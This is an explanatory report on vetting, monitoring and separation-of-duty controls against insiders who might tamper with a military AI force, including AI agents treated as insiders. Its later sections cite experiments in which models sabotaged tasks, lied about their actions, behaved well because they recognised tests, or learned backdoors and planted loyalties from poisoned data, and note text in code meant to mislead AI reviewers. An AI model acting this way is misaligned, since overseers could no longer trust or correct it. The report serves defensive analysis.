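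Real screening is probably less accurate than this. The council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies of specific incidents, usually mock crimes. When an examiner asks whether someone took a particular file home yesterday, it is fairly clear what counts as a lie. Screening questions are vaguer, such as whether someone has ever revealed secrets, and even an honest person may be unsure of the answer. The council found only one field study directly relevant to screening job applicants, and that study was flawed. The council also warned that spies might learn to beat the test. It concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

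In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed newer polygraph studies, found that their quality had hardly improved, and concluded that the council's findings still stood. Government practice has changed only in part. Congress told the Department of Energy to revise its polygraph program in light of the council's report, and the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed ending polygraph screening as one option. SEAD 4 forbids agencies from denying a clearance based on polygraph readings alone.

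The evidence for other kinds of vetting is also weak. Martin and Mercer write that many established practices in personnel security have little empirical support. Nobody has measured how often background investigations catch people who would later betray their employer, let alone join a coup. The 80% and 5% in the example above are therefore generous assumptions.

### Unfinished investigations and few refusals

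Vetting also fails when investigators do not do the work. USIS, once the federal government's largest private contractor for background investigations, conducted a 2011 check on Snowden. After a former employee reported the company, the Justice Department alleged that USIS had billed for at least 665,000 investigations between 2008 and 2012, about 40% of its cases in that period, without completing the quality reviews its contract required. USIS settled in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million that the government owed it, and no court found it liable. Many of those investigations may have been sound despite the missing reviews.

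Refusals are also rare. In fiscal 2021, Pentagon adjudicators closed 836,461 cases and denied or revoked 1,810, or about 0.2%. Jones warns that this is not a true refusal rate, because the total includes decisions about job suitability and alerts about people who already held clearances. Agencies also count refusals differently. In 2015 the CIA reported refusing 8.5% of applicants and the FBI 0.1%, but the FBI may reject unsuitable people before they reach the clearance stage. GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from 2024 and found 191 inaccurate or incomplete.

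At a rate of 0.2%, adjudicators would turn away about four of the 2,000 maintainers, far fewer than the hundred or so the imaginary test flagged. They would reject far fewer loyal engineers, but would catch the two disloyal ones only if those two also had the kinds of problems adjudicators look for.

Defenders of vetting can reply that refusals are a poor measure of its value. People with something to hide may never apply, and employers may not sponsor anyone they expect to fail. The National Research Council thought even polygraphs probably deter some bad applicants and prompt some confessions, as long as people believe the tests work. Vetting also catches obvious problems. For example, a proper investigation should have found the Akhter brothers' criminal records.

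This is a good reason to keep vetting, but deterrence works best on people who know they are doing something wrong. An engineer who expects to be defending the country has no reason to fear the investigation, as a thief or a foreign agent might. Plotters can also avoid the risk altogether by recruiting people who already have clearances.

### AI companies

To work on the Pentagon's classified networks, an AI company needs a facility clearance (official approval to handle classified work) and employees with personal clearances. Engineers may be able to train the models beforehand on the company's own network without either type of clearance.

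Companies disclose little about how they vet these engineers. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), most technology companies use ordinary commercial checks, which typically cover only criminal records and past jobs. Such checks would not reveal that someone was in heavy debt or in contact with a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its current security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, and that stopping them would take more investment than it had yet made (cited in Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*).

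Gekker and colleagues recommend that the government either extend formal clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs or help companies carry out selected parts of the process, such as checks for foreign intelligence ties, without issuing a clearance. Companies would also sort their staff into levels of access and vet them again when their access changed. The legal authority for some of this is unsettled. The experts behind the agenda ranked better background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of their ten most important priorities.

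Delaney and colleagues concentrate on disclosure. They want companies to report confidentially to regulators how they check people before hiring them for high-risk jobs, how many staff they have flagged, and how many employees have each level of access. These reports would at least show whether a company knows who can change its models. After Snowden, the NSA could not show that it knew this about its own systems.

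Both sets of recommendations would help against spies and thieves. Gekker and colleagues cite North Koreans who got remote jobs under stolen identities, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for China's benefit. But the checks they propose examine mostly the same things as a clearance does: money, foreign contacts, crime, drugs, past jobs and social media. These checks are no better at detecting a domestic power grab at an AI company than at the Pentagon.

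An engineer without a clearance can affect a classified system without connecting to it. Suppose the engineer prepares examples for training a company's general-purpose model. The company then copies the model onto a classified network, where cleared staff install it. Everyone who worked on the network had a clearance, yet the model's behaviour there depends partly on the engineer's examples. If some of those examples planted a narrow loyalty in the model, questioning it would probably not reveal the loyalty, as Lamerton and Roger's experiments showed.

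Delaney and colleagues warn that an insider could also tamper with the tests or automated graders that a company uses to train its next models. Martin and Mercer note that many technology companies leave fine-tuning, the later training that adjusts how a model responds, to poorly paid gig workers whose values are largely unknown.

SEAD 4 may offer a way to vet some of these people. It lets an agency treat a job as "sensitive" if the person doing it could seriously harm national security, even without access to classified information, and it covers contractors. This fits an engineer who can change how a military model behaves. But the job must be within an agency or in support of one, and it is unclear whether work on a general commercial product qualifies. Vetting everyone who contributes to such a product would also be a huge task. The Pentagon could more realistically require companies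 to restrict who can change the versions it uses, and vet that smaller group. Those versions would still be built on a general model that many unvetted people had helped to train.

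## Checking people after they are cleared: continuous vetting and monitoring

A security clearance reflects what investigators knew about someone on a particular date. Since most known insiders became a threat only after joining, a force also has to watch for changes in the maintainers it already trusts. The United States searches official records for signs of trouble in cleared people's lives, and it records what they do on classified computers.

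### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

Under the old system, investigators re-examined people with a secret clearance every ten years and people with a top-secret clearance every five, according to the Department of War. Jones writes in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* that officials extended the five-year interval to six years during a backlog. An engineer arrested a year after an investigation could keep full access for years unless someone reported the arrest.

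Continuous vetting replaces the periodic investigation with automated checks. Once an agency enrols a person, computers search criminal, terrorism, credit, financial, foreign travel and public records for anything new about them. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, a match produces an alert, and staff decide whether it is valid and worth pursuing. If so, investigators gather the facts. An adjudicator may then leave the clearance in place, perhaps after helping the person deal with the problem, or may suspend or revoke it.

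Agencies learn of arrests through Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps a person's fingerprints and notifies the agency when that person's criminal record changes. DCSA was due to begin extending it to contractors in general in April 2026, starting with those whose fingerprints it had received since May 2018 (DCSA, 2026). It had set no date for contractors without fingerprints on file. The ClearanceJobs Blog reports that Rap Back covered about 602,000 people at one point in 2024 and had produced 2,232 alerts that year, 1,258 of them for arrests.

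DCSA estimates that continuous vetting finds problems about three years earlier in high-risk jobs and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones, according to the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform. An earlier version of this estimate, in DCSA (2021), measured the time left until the next reinvestigation was due to begin, not how soon after an offence the alert arrived.

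Under the old system, top-secret reinvestigations included interviews with the employee and people who knew them, which could reveal changes that no database contained. Cleared contractors now fill in a new questionnaire every five years instead. Investigators can still open a full reinvestigation after a serious alert. The Energy Department already reinvestigates people only when an alert raises questions, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security.

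### The position in mid-2026

DCSA retired periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. By then, agencies had enrolled 78% of the vetted federal workforce in continuous vetting, the Performance Accountability Council reported. They had already enrolled people in national security jobs. Most of the people not yet enrolled held low-risk jobs or "public trust" jobs, whose holders could damage confidence in the government without harming national security. Agencies had enrolled 54% of public trust staff, up from 35% a quarter earlier, and had not yet started enrolling low-risk staff.

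The council nevertheless rated its own progress on risk management "Poor". It had lowered the rating from "Fair" a quarter earlier because agencies were adopting the reforms too slowly, and it now also blamed delays in improving the checks. People in national security jobs are on the middle of three versions of continuous vetting. The council expects to move them to the fullest version in fiscal 2028, if the new computer system is ready.

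Enrolment figures can also overstate coverage. In 2025 GAO reported that the system was not yet checking every public trust employee on its lists, as DCSA's director had confirmed. About half of the agencies GAO surveyed, but only about 22% of contractors, said the wider reform had improved their ability to manage risk when bringing in new staff.

In an automated force, continuous vetting covers most engineers who hold clearances, but it probably doesn't cover a vendor's engineer who has no clearance and prepares training data on the company's own network.

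### How many alerts arise, and how many people lose access

*Personnel Vetting*, GAO testimony by Czyz (2026), reports that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Jones measured the bars on an unlabelled official chart and estimates that new actionable alerts peaked near 125,000 that summer, then fell to about 50,000 a quarter. The lower figure fits the council's rate of 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people each quarter. At that rate, the hypothetical force of 2,000 maintainers would generate about 90 alerts a year.

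The number of alerts awaiting investigation at DCSA tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*.

Agencies evidently count alerts in different ways. The Department of Homeland Security alone handled more than 500,000 in one quarter, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). The department rated 92% of them low risk and 2% high risk, and took an average of 13 days to review them.

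The council's quarterly reports do not include the number of people who lose access because of an alert. The most useful figures are old and cover only contractors. In fiscal 2021, DCSA had enrolled about 975,000 of them and received 44,000 valid alerts, of which 19,000 required action. The alerts concerned 16,000 people. DCSA also broke down the cases that ended in a denied or revoked clearance by source. The largest source accounted for 1,153 cases, so continuous vetting produced at most that many, or about 7% of the number of people with alerts. The true share was probably lower, because DCSA counted continuous vetting together with incident reports. From May 2016 to December 2017, officials revoked 51 clearances in a program that had enrolled 1.1 million people, according to ClearanceJobs.

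Revocations can be low even when the system is working, because many alerts concern debts, which people can pay off. But nobody outside the government can tell whether officials are being sensible or careless without knowing how many alerts they resolve and how. Contractors asked DCSA for more of this information in September 2026, and Jamison reports that the agency was still collecting it. Meanwhile, unresolved alerts had kept some contractor employees from moving to new jobs.

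Losing a clearance may not remove all of an engineer's access. Jones explains in *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee* that when the government suspends someone's eligibility, their employer must immediately cut off their access to classified information. Under the rule, the employer decides everything else. An engineer could therefore lose access to a classified network and still be able to change code on the company's unclassified one.

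### Insider-threat programs and user monitoring

Continuous vetting mostly covers life outside work, while insider-threat programs also cover behaviour on the job. In 2011, President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up these programs after the Army analyst Chelsea Manning gave a huge collection of files to WikiLeaks. Standards issued the following year require agencies to monitor users on all classified networks.

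Monitoring software can record keystrokes, emails and chats, take screenshots, and follow a file as someone copies or renames it. It selects activity for review by applying fixed rules, such as an alert for any large copy to a removable drive, and by scoring how far people depart from their own habits or those of colleagues in similar jobs. Analysts in a central office read the resulting alerts alongside personnel and security records, then decide whether to speak to a supervisor or call in investigators.

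Senator and colleagues tested this kind of scoring in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013). They used a real company's records of about 5,500 employees, into which a separate team had inserted invented cases of misconduct. The invented cases appeared 65 times as often as they would have by chance among the 50 days of individual activity that the system ranked as most suspicious. But real misconduct is rare. If one day of activity in 1,000 were malicious, about three of those 50 alerts would be real, and analysts would also have to investigate the other 47.

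False alarms add up because the software checks everyone every day. The 2,000 maintainers would work about 500,000 days in a year. If the software wrongly flagged one day in 1,000, analysts would have 500 false alarms to clear, or two every working day. A small office could manage that. For the Pentagon's roughly 3 million personnel, the same error rate would produce about 750,000 false alarms a year. Officials can raise the alert threshold to reduce that number, but a patient insider can then stay below it.

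Maintainers are particularly hard to score. Administrators copy large files, work at night and change other people's permissions as part of their jobs, and a small team has few colleagues to compare them with. Some of them also maintain the monitoring software. Monitoring is also better at catching theft than tampering. A log may show that an engineer added 200 examples to a training set, as assigned, but someone has to examine the examples to find out whether they are harmful.

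### The nuclear Personnel Reliability Program

The Personnel Reliability Program, the strictest long-running American system for checking staff, has covered nuclear weapons maintenance technicians, as well as launch crews and guards, since the 1960s. Before certifying someone, a commander or other responsible official reviews their clearance, personnel file and medical history, and interviews them. Afterwards, supervisors, medical staff and colleagues must report anything that might affect the person's reliability, including heavy drinking, new medication or severe stress. The official can take someone off nuclear duty the same day without proving they did anything wrong.

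The program removed far more people than continuous vetting appears to. In the mid-1970s it covered about 120,000 people and decertified about 5,000 a year. By 1990 both numbers had fallen by roughly half. The annual decertification rate ranged from about 2.5% to 5% over the whole period. Drug abuse was a leading reason for removal.

| System | People removed | Equivalent for 2,000 maintainers |
|---|---|---|
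| Early continuous vetting, 2016–2017 | 51 of about 1.1 million enrolled, over 20 months | About 0.1 over 20 months |
| Continuous vetting of contractors, fiscal 2021 | At most 1,153 of about 975,000 | At most 2.4 a year |
| Personnel Reliability Program, 1975–1990 | About 2.5% to 5% a year | 50 to 100 a year |

Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford, studied these figures in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991). Everyone removed had already passed the initial screening, so Abrams concluded that the screening admitted many unstable people and that others probably remained undetected. In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* (2001), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that other nuclear states should expect a similar share of unreliable people among those who guard their weapons, and that the danger is greater where some of them may sympathise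 with extremists.

A more favourable reading is that a high removal rate may be a sign of commanders acting early, since a program that removes people for drinking or stress will remove many who would never have done any harm. The removals alone are not enough to tell which reading is right, because nobody knows how many dangerous people stayed in.

A military AI force could copy the program for its most powerful maintainers, though such a program would not be designed to find supporters of a coup. Among the 20 people with signing or release rights, it would remove about one person every one to two years, which the force could probably manage. Covering all 2,000 would be much harder, particularly if replacements took months to clear and train.

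### What leaves no record

The record checks work best on problems that involve the police or a bank. By June 2019, about 55% of the Pentagon's alerts concerned money and 26% concerned crime, with most of the rest involving alcohol and drugs, according to the ClearanceJobs Blog's *Update on DoD Continuous Evaluation Alert Statistics*. Foreign relatives and overseas connections do not trigger an alert, ClearanceJobs notes, even though applicants must list them on their first questionnaire.

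A change of political allegiance may leave no record, because attending a rally or joining a lawful movement is not an offence. If a maintainer takes part in a coup, the arrest that Rap Back reports will come too late.

Colleagues are the people most likely to notice such a change. Timothy Hale-Cusanelli, an Army reservist, worked as a security contractor at a Navy weapons station in New Jersey and held a secret clearance when he entered the US Capitol during the riot of 6 January 2021. Navy investigators later interviewed 44 of his co-workers, and 34 described him as holding extremist views, according to federal prosecutors. A jury convicted him in 2022, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025 along with most of the other rioters.

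Federal rules require cleared people to report their own problems and serious concerns about each other, but many do neither. About 8,000 of the contractor alerts in fiscal 2021 concerned matters that the employee should have reported but had not, according to the ClearanceJobs Blog's *8,000 Continuous Vetting Alerts Were Not Reported Beforehand by Clearance Holders*. In a 2003 study for the Pentagon, Wood and Marshall-Mies found that employees were willing to report conduct clearly connected to spying, but were reluctant to report a colleague's drinking or money troubles because they did not want to ruin someone's career over something that might be harmless. A colleague's political views are even less clear-cut, and the employee may share them.

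Strict rules do not remove people's reluctance to report colleagues. In 2014 the Air Force discovered that dozens of nuclear launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known that others were cheating. All of them worked under the Personnel Reliability Program, which depends on colleagues speaking up. In Teixeira's unit, colleagues noticed his behavior, and some of them kept details from security officials.

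Contractors face another obstacle in that the government may know something about an employee that they do not. According to NISPPAC, a policy on sharing such insider-threat information had been in development for more than three years by March 2026 and was awaiting the Director of National Intelligence's signature.

### AI agents as insiders

AI agents, models that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, now do some of the maintenance work. They may write code, install updates or manage accounts with the same rights as a human administrator. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the US government treat such models as insiders. A misaligned model is one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended.

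Pistillo and colleagues argue that an insider needs only authorised access and the ability to do harm with it. Official definitions include accidental harm, so a model can count as an insider threat whether or not it can have malicious intentions. Models already run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and staff can use GenAI.mil to build agents that work with some of the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data. In experiments, models have sabotaged tasks, lied about their actions and secretly tried to use restricted tools. Pistillo and colleagues accept that this does not prove models will behave the same way in real use. Many insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover an agent.

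They recommend that agencies test each model under hostile conditions that resemble its actual job, monitor it continuously and block harmful actions, and add controls that would limit the damage if both testing and monitoring failed. Agencies should also define in advance what behaviour would make a model lose its access, much as the adjudicative guidelines do for people.

The proposal calls the risks from models and people "functionally indistinguishable". That overstates the similarity, because some checks on people work well for software but others hardly apply.

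| Check on a person | Would it work for an AI agent? |
|---|---|
| Background investigation | Partly. An agent has no former neighbours, but investigators can inspect its training data and vet the people who trained it, if the developer cooperates. |
| Arrest, credit and travel records | No. The nearest substitute is a shared record of misbehaviour by the same model elsewhere. |
| Interview | Partly. Testers can question a model thousands of times, but questioning mostly failed to expose the loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted. |
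| Monitoring of computer use | Yes. Software can log every action an agent takes, although people will need other software to help read the logs. |
| Colleagues' reports | Partly. Another agent could raise an alarm, but a copy of the same model may have the same fault. |
| Suspension | Yes, within seconds, provided that someone else can do the work. |

A model may behave well in testing because it has recognised the test, just as a person may behave well because they know they are being vetted. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary by Martin and Mercer for the British defence institute RUSI, predicts that AI insiders will be harder to catch than human ones because they can learn more about how to avoid detection. It adds that security staff already struggle to identify reliable warning signs in people and know even less about what to look for in a model. Deterrence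 may not work on models either, because a human insider has a career and freedom to lose, while it is unclear what threat, if any, would restrain a model.

The biggest difference between human and AI maintainers is that the AI maintainers can all be copies of one model. The earlier example assumed that two of 2,000 human maintainers were disloyal, and the other 1,998 might notice them. If 2,000 copies of one model did the same work, a planted loyalty would probably be in all of them or none. A force could reduce this risk by using models from several developers, though models trained on similar data may still share some faults. It would also need to repeat its tests after every update, since a new version could behave differently from the one that passed.

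Pistillo and colleagues focus on models that pursue goals nobody intended. But coup plotters might do better with an agent that does exactly what they tell it. If an administrator orders such an agent to ground certain drones, it may comply without any sign of misalignment. The logs therefore need to show who gave each instruction and reach someone the administrator does not control.

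## Making sure no one can change the system alone

Separation of duties divides a task so that no one person can complete it alone. An engineer who wants to misuse a system therefore has to recruit or deceive colleagues. Unlike clearances and monitoring, this control can work even when nobody notices that a maintainer has become dangerous.

The US standards agency NIST includes separation of duties in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal systems. Organisations decide which duties to separate, then set each person's access to match. For example, the people who grant access should not also run the audit logs. A related control, dual authorisation, requires two people to approve a sensitive command before it runs. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person could put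 the public at risk.

### One change, from keyboard to drone

Suppose an engineer in the hypothetical force rewrites the software that tells a drone what to do when it loses contact with its operator. A careful force would handle the change like this:

| Step | Who must be a different person | What the control stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | The administrator who grants the engineer's access | Anonymous changes, and changes by people with no right to edit this code | Anything an authorised engineer writes |
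| Two-person review | A reviewer who wrote none of the change | Obvious sabotage and many mistakes | A flaw the reviewer misses or agrees to ignore |
| Automated build | The administrator of the build service, who writes no drone software | Software that someone put together privately from unreviewed code | Tampering by that administrator |
| Testing | Testers who do not answer to the author | Changes that break normal functions | Behaviour that appears only in conditions nobody tested |
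| Signing | Key holders who neither wrote nor reviewed the change | Software that skipped an earlier step, if the key holders check | A harmful change with its paperwork in order |
| Release | A release manager, who updates a few drones first | A faulty update reaching every drone at once | A flaw that stays inactive during the trial |
| Installation | A technician who cannot sign software | Unsigned software, which the drone rejects | Harmful signed software, or tampering with the hardware |
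| Logging | A log keeper outside the engineering team | Secret deletion of the evidence | The harm itself, if nobody reads the log in time |

Only the reviewer and the testers examine what the change does. The later steps mostly check that each drone receives the software the reviewer approved. If the reviewer approves a harmful change and the testers miss it, the rest of the process will deliver it to the whole force with a valid signature.

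Separation also fails if one person can switch it off. Administrators can often exempt someone from review, and many teams keep an emergency account for urgent repairs. At the CIA, Schulte restored his own rights to a project. A force should require a second person to approve any change to the review rules, and should alert someone outside the team whenever anyone uses the emergency account. Approval of any change should lapse if its author edits it afterwards.

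### Builds that other people can check

Engineers write source code, which other engineers can read. A build turns it into the file that the machine runs, which is much harder to read. Anyone who controls the build can tamper with the software without changing the source code. In 2020, hackers whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence officers did this to SolarWinds, a company whose network software many federal agencies used. As many as 18,000 customers installed the altered update, which carried the company's genuine signature. An administrator of the build service would already have the access that the hackers had to break in to get.

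SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, sets levels of protection against software tampering. At its first build level, each file comes with a record of the source code and process that produced it. At the second, a dedicated build service creates and signs that record, so engineers can no longer build releases on their own computers. The third level requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key out of the engineers' reach, which makes the record hard to forge. SLSA has separate levels for source code, and the highest requires two-person review.

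An administrator of the build service could still tamper with a build, but reproducible builds make this easier to detect. Engineers remove anything that varies from one build to the next, such as the time of day, so that the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same file. A second team then builds the software on its own machines and compares the results. An insider would have to corrupt both builds in the same way to avoid detection.

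The comparison can miss harmful code if both teams use the same corrupted compiler (the program that translates source code into a runnable file). The computer scientist Ken Thompson described this danger in 1984. The comparison will also miss any harmful code that a reviewer has approved, because both teams will produce identical copies of it.

### Splitting the signing key

A drone will run anything that carries the right signature, so nobody should hold the whole signing key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key among several people. Suppose the force wants any three of five custodians to be able to sign. It picks a random curve of the form

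f(x) = s + ax + bx²

where s is the key, and gives each custodian one point on the curve. Three points are enough to work out the curve and therefore s. Two points fit a different curve for every possible value of s, so two custodians together learn nothing about the key. (Real systems use a special kind of arithmetic, over a finite field, to make this exactly true.) Newer methods, called threshold signatures, let each custodian produce part of a signature, so the whole key never has to exist in one place.

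Custodians should come from different chains of command, because a single commander might otherwise be able to give all five the same order. If each custodian had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least three of the five were disloyal would be about one in 100 million, but this calculation leaves out plotters who recruit custodians deliberately. Splitting the key still makes a plot riskier, because every person the plotters approach might report them. If each approach carries a one-in-four chance of being reported, plotters who need three custodians will avoid exposure only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

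Split custody can also delay legitimate updates. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, needs at least three of seven custodians at a site to use the system's master key. In February 2020 it had to postpone a signing ceremony because a safe would not open. A similar delay could leave an army's drones without an urgent repair during a war.

Custodians usually cannot read the file they are signing, but they can check who reviewed the change, whether the two builds match and what the testers reported. If they sign without making those checks, the engineer who sends them the file in effect controls the key.

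### The arithmetic of two-person review

Suppose two of the 200 engineers who can change the force's code are secretly working together, and one submits a harmful change.

Authors who choose their own reviewers can send every change to an accomplice. If a computer instead picks the reviewer at random from the other 199 engineers, it will pick the accomplice about 0.5% of the time. Random assignment therefore costs little and protects very effectively against collusion.

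It does nothing about honest reviewers who miss the flaw. If d is the chance that an honest reviewer spots it, the chance that the change passes under random assignment is

1/199 + (198/199) × (1 − d)

If honest reviewers spot half of planted flaws, 50.3% of harmful changes pass. Collusion adds almost nothing to that figure, since 50% would pass without any accomplice. If honest reviewers spot 90% of flaws, about 10.5% of harmful changes pass. Collusion becomes as large a problem as honest error only when honest reviewers spot about 99.5% of flaws.

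These figures assume that any of the 199 engineers could do the review. If only four people understand the drone's flight software and two of them are colluding, a reviewer chosen at random from the author's three colleagues will be the accomplice one time in three. About 67% of harmful changes then pass, even if honest reviewers catch half of the ones they check. A force can reduce this risk by training more people on its most sensitive code.

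Picking a second reviewer at random from the team of 200 would cut a planted flaw's chance of passing review from 50.3% to about 25%, provided the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. But an insider can try more than once, because a planted flaw often looks like a mistake. An author whose change fails review can apologise, fix it and plant another flaw a month later. With one reviewer each time, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is about 88%. A record of each author's security flaws might reveal a pattern, although the engineers who write the most code will also make the most innocent mistakes.

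### How often reviewers find security flaws

Experiments suggest that code reviewers who spot half of planted flaws are doing well. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of code containing two security flaws. One flaw wrote users' passwords to a log, and the other protected passwords with an outdated method. Of the 33 developers given no special instructions, one (3%) found the logging flaw and seven (21%) found the outdated method. Of the 41 told to look for security problems, 46% found the logging flaw and 61% found the outdated method. Giving other reviewers a security checklist as well made no significant difference, even when the checklist covered only issues relevant to that code.

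*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which 146 developers each reviewed a code change containing one security flaw. Of the 80 who were given a well-known textbook flaw, 52 found it, but only 14 of the other 66 found a less familiar flaw with the same underlying cause. After the researchers told the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again, 60 of the 146 (41%) still missed it.

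The participants in both experiments were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code, and nothing bad would happen if they missed a flaw, so an army's reviewers might be more careful. But the flaws were typical programming mistakes, whereas an insider would choose a flaw that colleagues were likely to miss. A detection rate of 50% may therefore be optimistic for planted flaws.

Studies of real projects also suggest that careful review matters more than extra reviewers. According to *SeRe* (2026), Thompson and Wagner found that among 3,126 open-source projects, those with more thorough reviews had fewer vulnerabilities, but the number of reviewers made little difference. If that holds for an army, a second reviewer would achieve much less than the calculation suggests. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) describes another study, which compared 516 reviews that caught security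 flaws in Google's Chromium OS with 374 that missed them. Longer reviews were more likely to catch flaws, and reviews of changes spread across many folders were less likely to. A force could apply these findings by keeping changes small, giving reviewers enough time and telling them to look for sabotage.

A force might also hide the author's name from code reviewers. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. The engineers rated code as slightly less secure when the label attributed it to a junior engineer rather than a principal engineer, a much higher rank. They left about as many comments either way, so it is unclear whether they would have caught fewer flaws in a senior colleague's code. But senior engineers often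 have the most access, so a force has good reason not to give them easier reviews.

### AI reviewers

AI can review every change without getting tired. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested three models on flaws that Airbnb had found and fixed in its own software. They showed each model 40 changes that had introduced a flaw, without saying that anything was wrong. They also asked the models to search the company's code as it stood just before engineers fixed each of 49 flaws.

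| Model | Flaws found when reviewing the change | Flaws found when searching existing code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18% | 37% |

These flaws had all reached Airbnb's working software, so the models caught some of what earlier checks had missed. Developers have since released stronger models, which probably do better. But the samples were small and came from one company, and the researchers did not measure false alarms. No one had designed the flaws to fool a reviewer, either.

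Opus 4.7 judged 12 of the 40 changes without opening any other file, mostly when the edits were small, such as a changed setting or a one-line adjustment. This weakness is particularly relevant to sabotage because an insider may need to change only one line. A force could require its AI reviewers to examine the surrounding code however small the change is.

An engineer who maintains an AI reviewer and can edit its instructions may be able to make it ignore certain flaws. Code can also contain text meant to mislead an AI reviewer. To avoid shared faults, the AI reviewer should come from a different developer than the model that wrote the code. A human should review the code too. Delaney and colleagues want AI companies to report how much AI-written code goes into use without human review, and what share of known bad behaviour their AI monitors catch. An army could ask its suppliers for the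 same figures.

### XZ Utils: two years of earning trust

XZ Utils is a free compression program that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. The following year, several people whom nobody in the project seemed to know complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Jia Tan gradually took on more of the work and by 2023 could both approve changes and publish releases.

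In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor that could have given its creator control of many Linux computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it the next month while investigating why logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached only a few Linux versions, mostly test versions. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, and many researchers suspect a government.

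The XZ Utils project had no rule that a second person must approve a release, and nobody checked that the release package matched the public source code. Reproducible builds alone would not have replaced that check, because Linux distributors who built the program from Jia Tan's package would all have got the same result, backdoor included.

Unlike the XZ Utils project, an army knows who its engineers are. But an engineer with a real name and a clean record could still earn trust and then abuse it, as the XZ Utils attacker did. Two years of good work is a normal way to earn release rights, and colleagues tend to check trusted people less. The second-approval rule therefore has to apply as strictly to a project's most trusted engineer as to a new one.

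### Why code review does not reach model weights

Nobody can read an AI model's weights and work out what they do, as a reviewer can with a line of code. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and its behaviour depends on how they work together.

No one could read all the training data either. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens (word fragments), or roughly 75 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than half a million years to read them.

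A very small amount of malicious training data can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, the largest with 13 billion weights. They estimate that, for a much larger model with a filter that removed 99.9% of malicious documents, an outsider would need to supply about 250,000, still only about 0.0003% of the training data. An insider who could add documents after the filtering would need only 250. The estimate assumes that much larger models are equally vulnerable, and it covers only a simple backdoor, which is far less sophisticated than a broad secret loyalty.

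People can at least read the smaller datasets used to adapt a model for military work. Reading 10,000 examples at a minute each would take about 170 hours, so two people could each read the whole set in about a month. This would catch crude tampering, but some poisoned data looks innocent. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, an AI judge had exact details of how the attack worked and the behaviour it was meant to produce, but still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. In another, a model learned a backdoor even though neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in its training data. Data inspection is therefore less dependable than Lamerton and Roger's results might suggest, and audits of the finished model can also miss secret loyalties.

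### Controlling data and training

Because inspection can fail, Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to tightly control who can change the data and the weights. Developers would record where each piece of data came from and, if a model generated it, which one. They would log every edit, keep the data in storage that nobody can secretly overwrite, and require more than one person to approve changes. These measures would make it harder for an insider to slip in new examples and easier to trace the source of a problem, but they could not show that an approved source was harmless.

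Developers would also take a digital fingerprint of each saved version of the model and sign it. Before a model went into use, several people would have to approve it, and someone independent would check that its fingerprint matched the approved version's. A finished model does not change unless someone changes it, so this check should catch an insider who swaps in different weights.

The weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare. If developers could repeat a training run exactly, an auditor could rerun it and check whether the result matched, much as a second team checks a reproducible build. But large training runs do not normally give identical results. Saving the weights and data at every step would help auditors, but would probably take too much storage. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on both problems. Until someone solves them,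 a force can verify that it received the model its supplier approved, but has much weaker evidence about how the supplier made it.

### The SL5 draft standard

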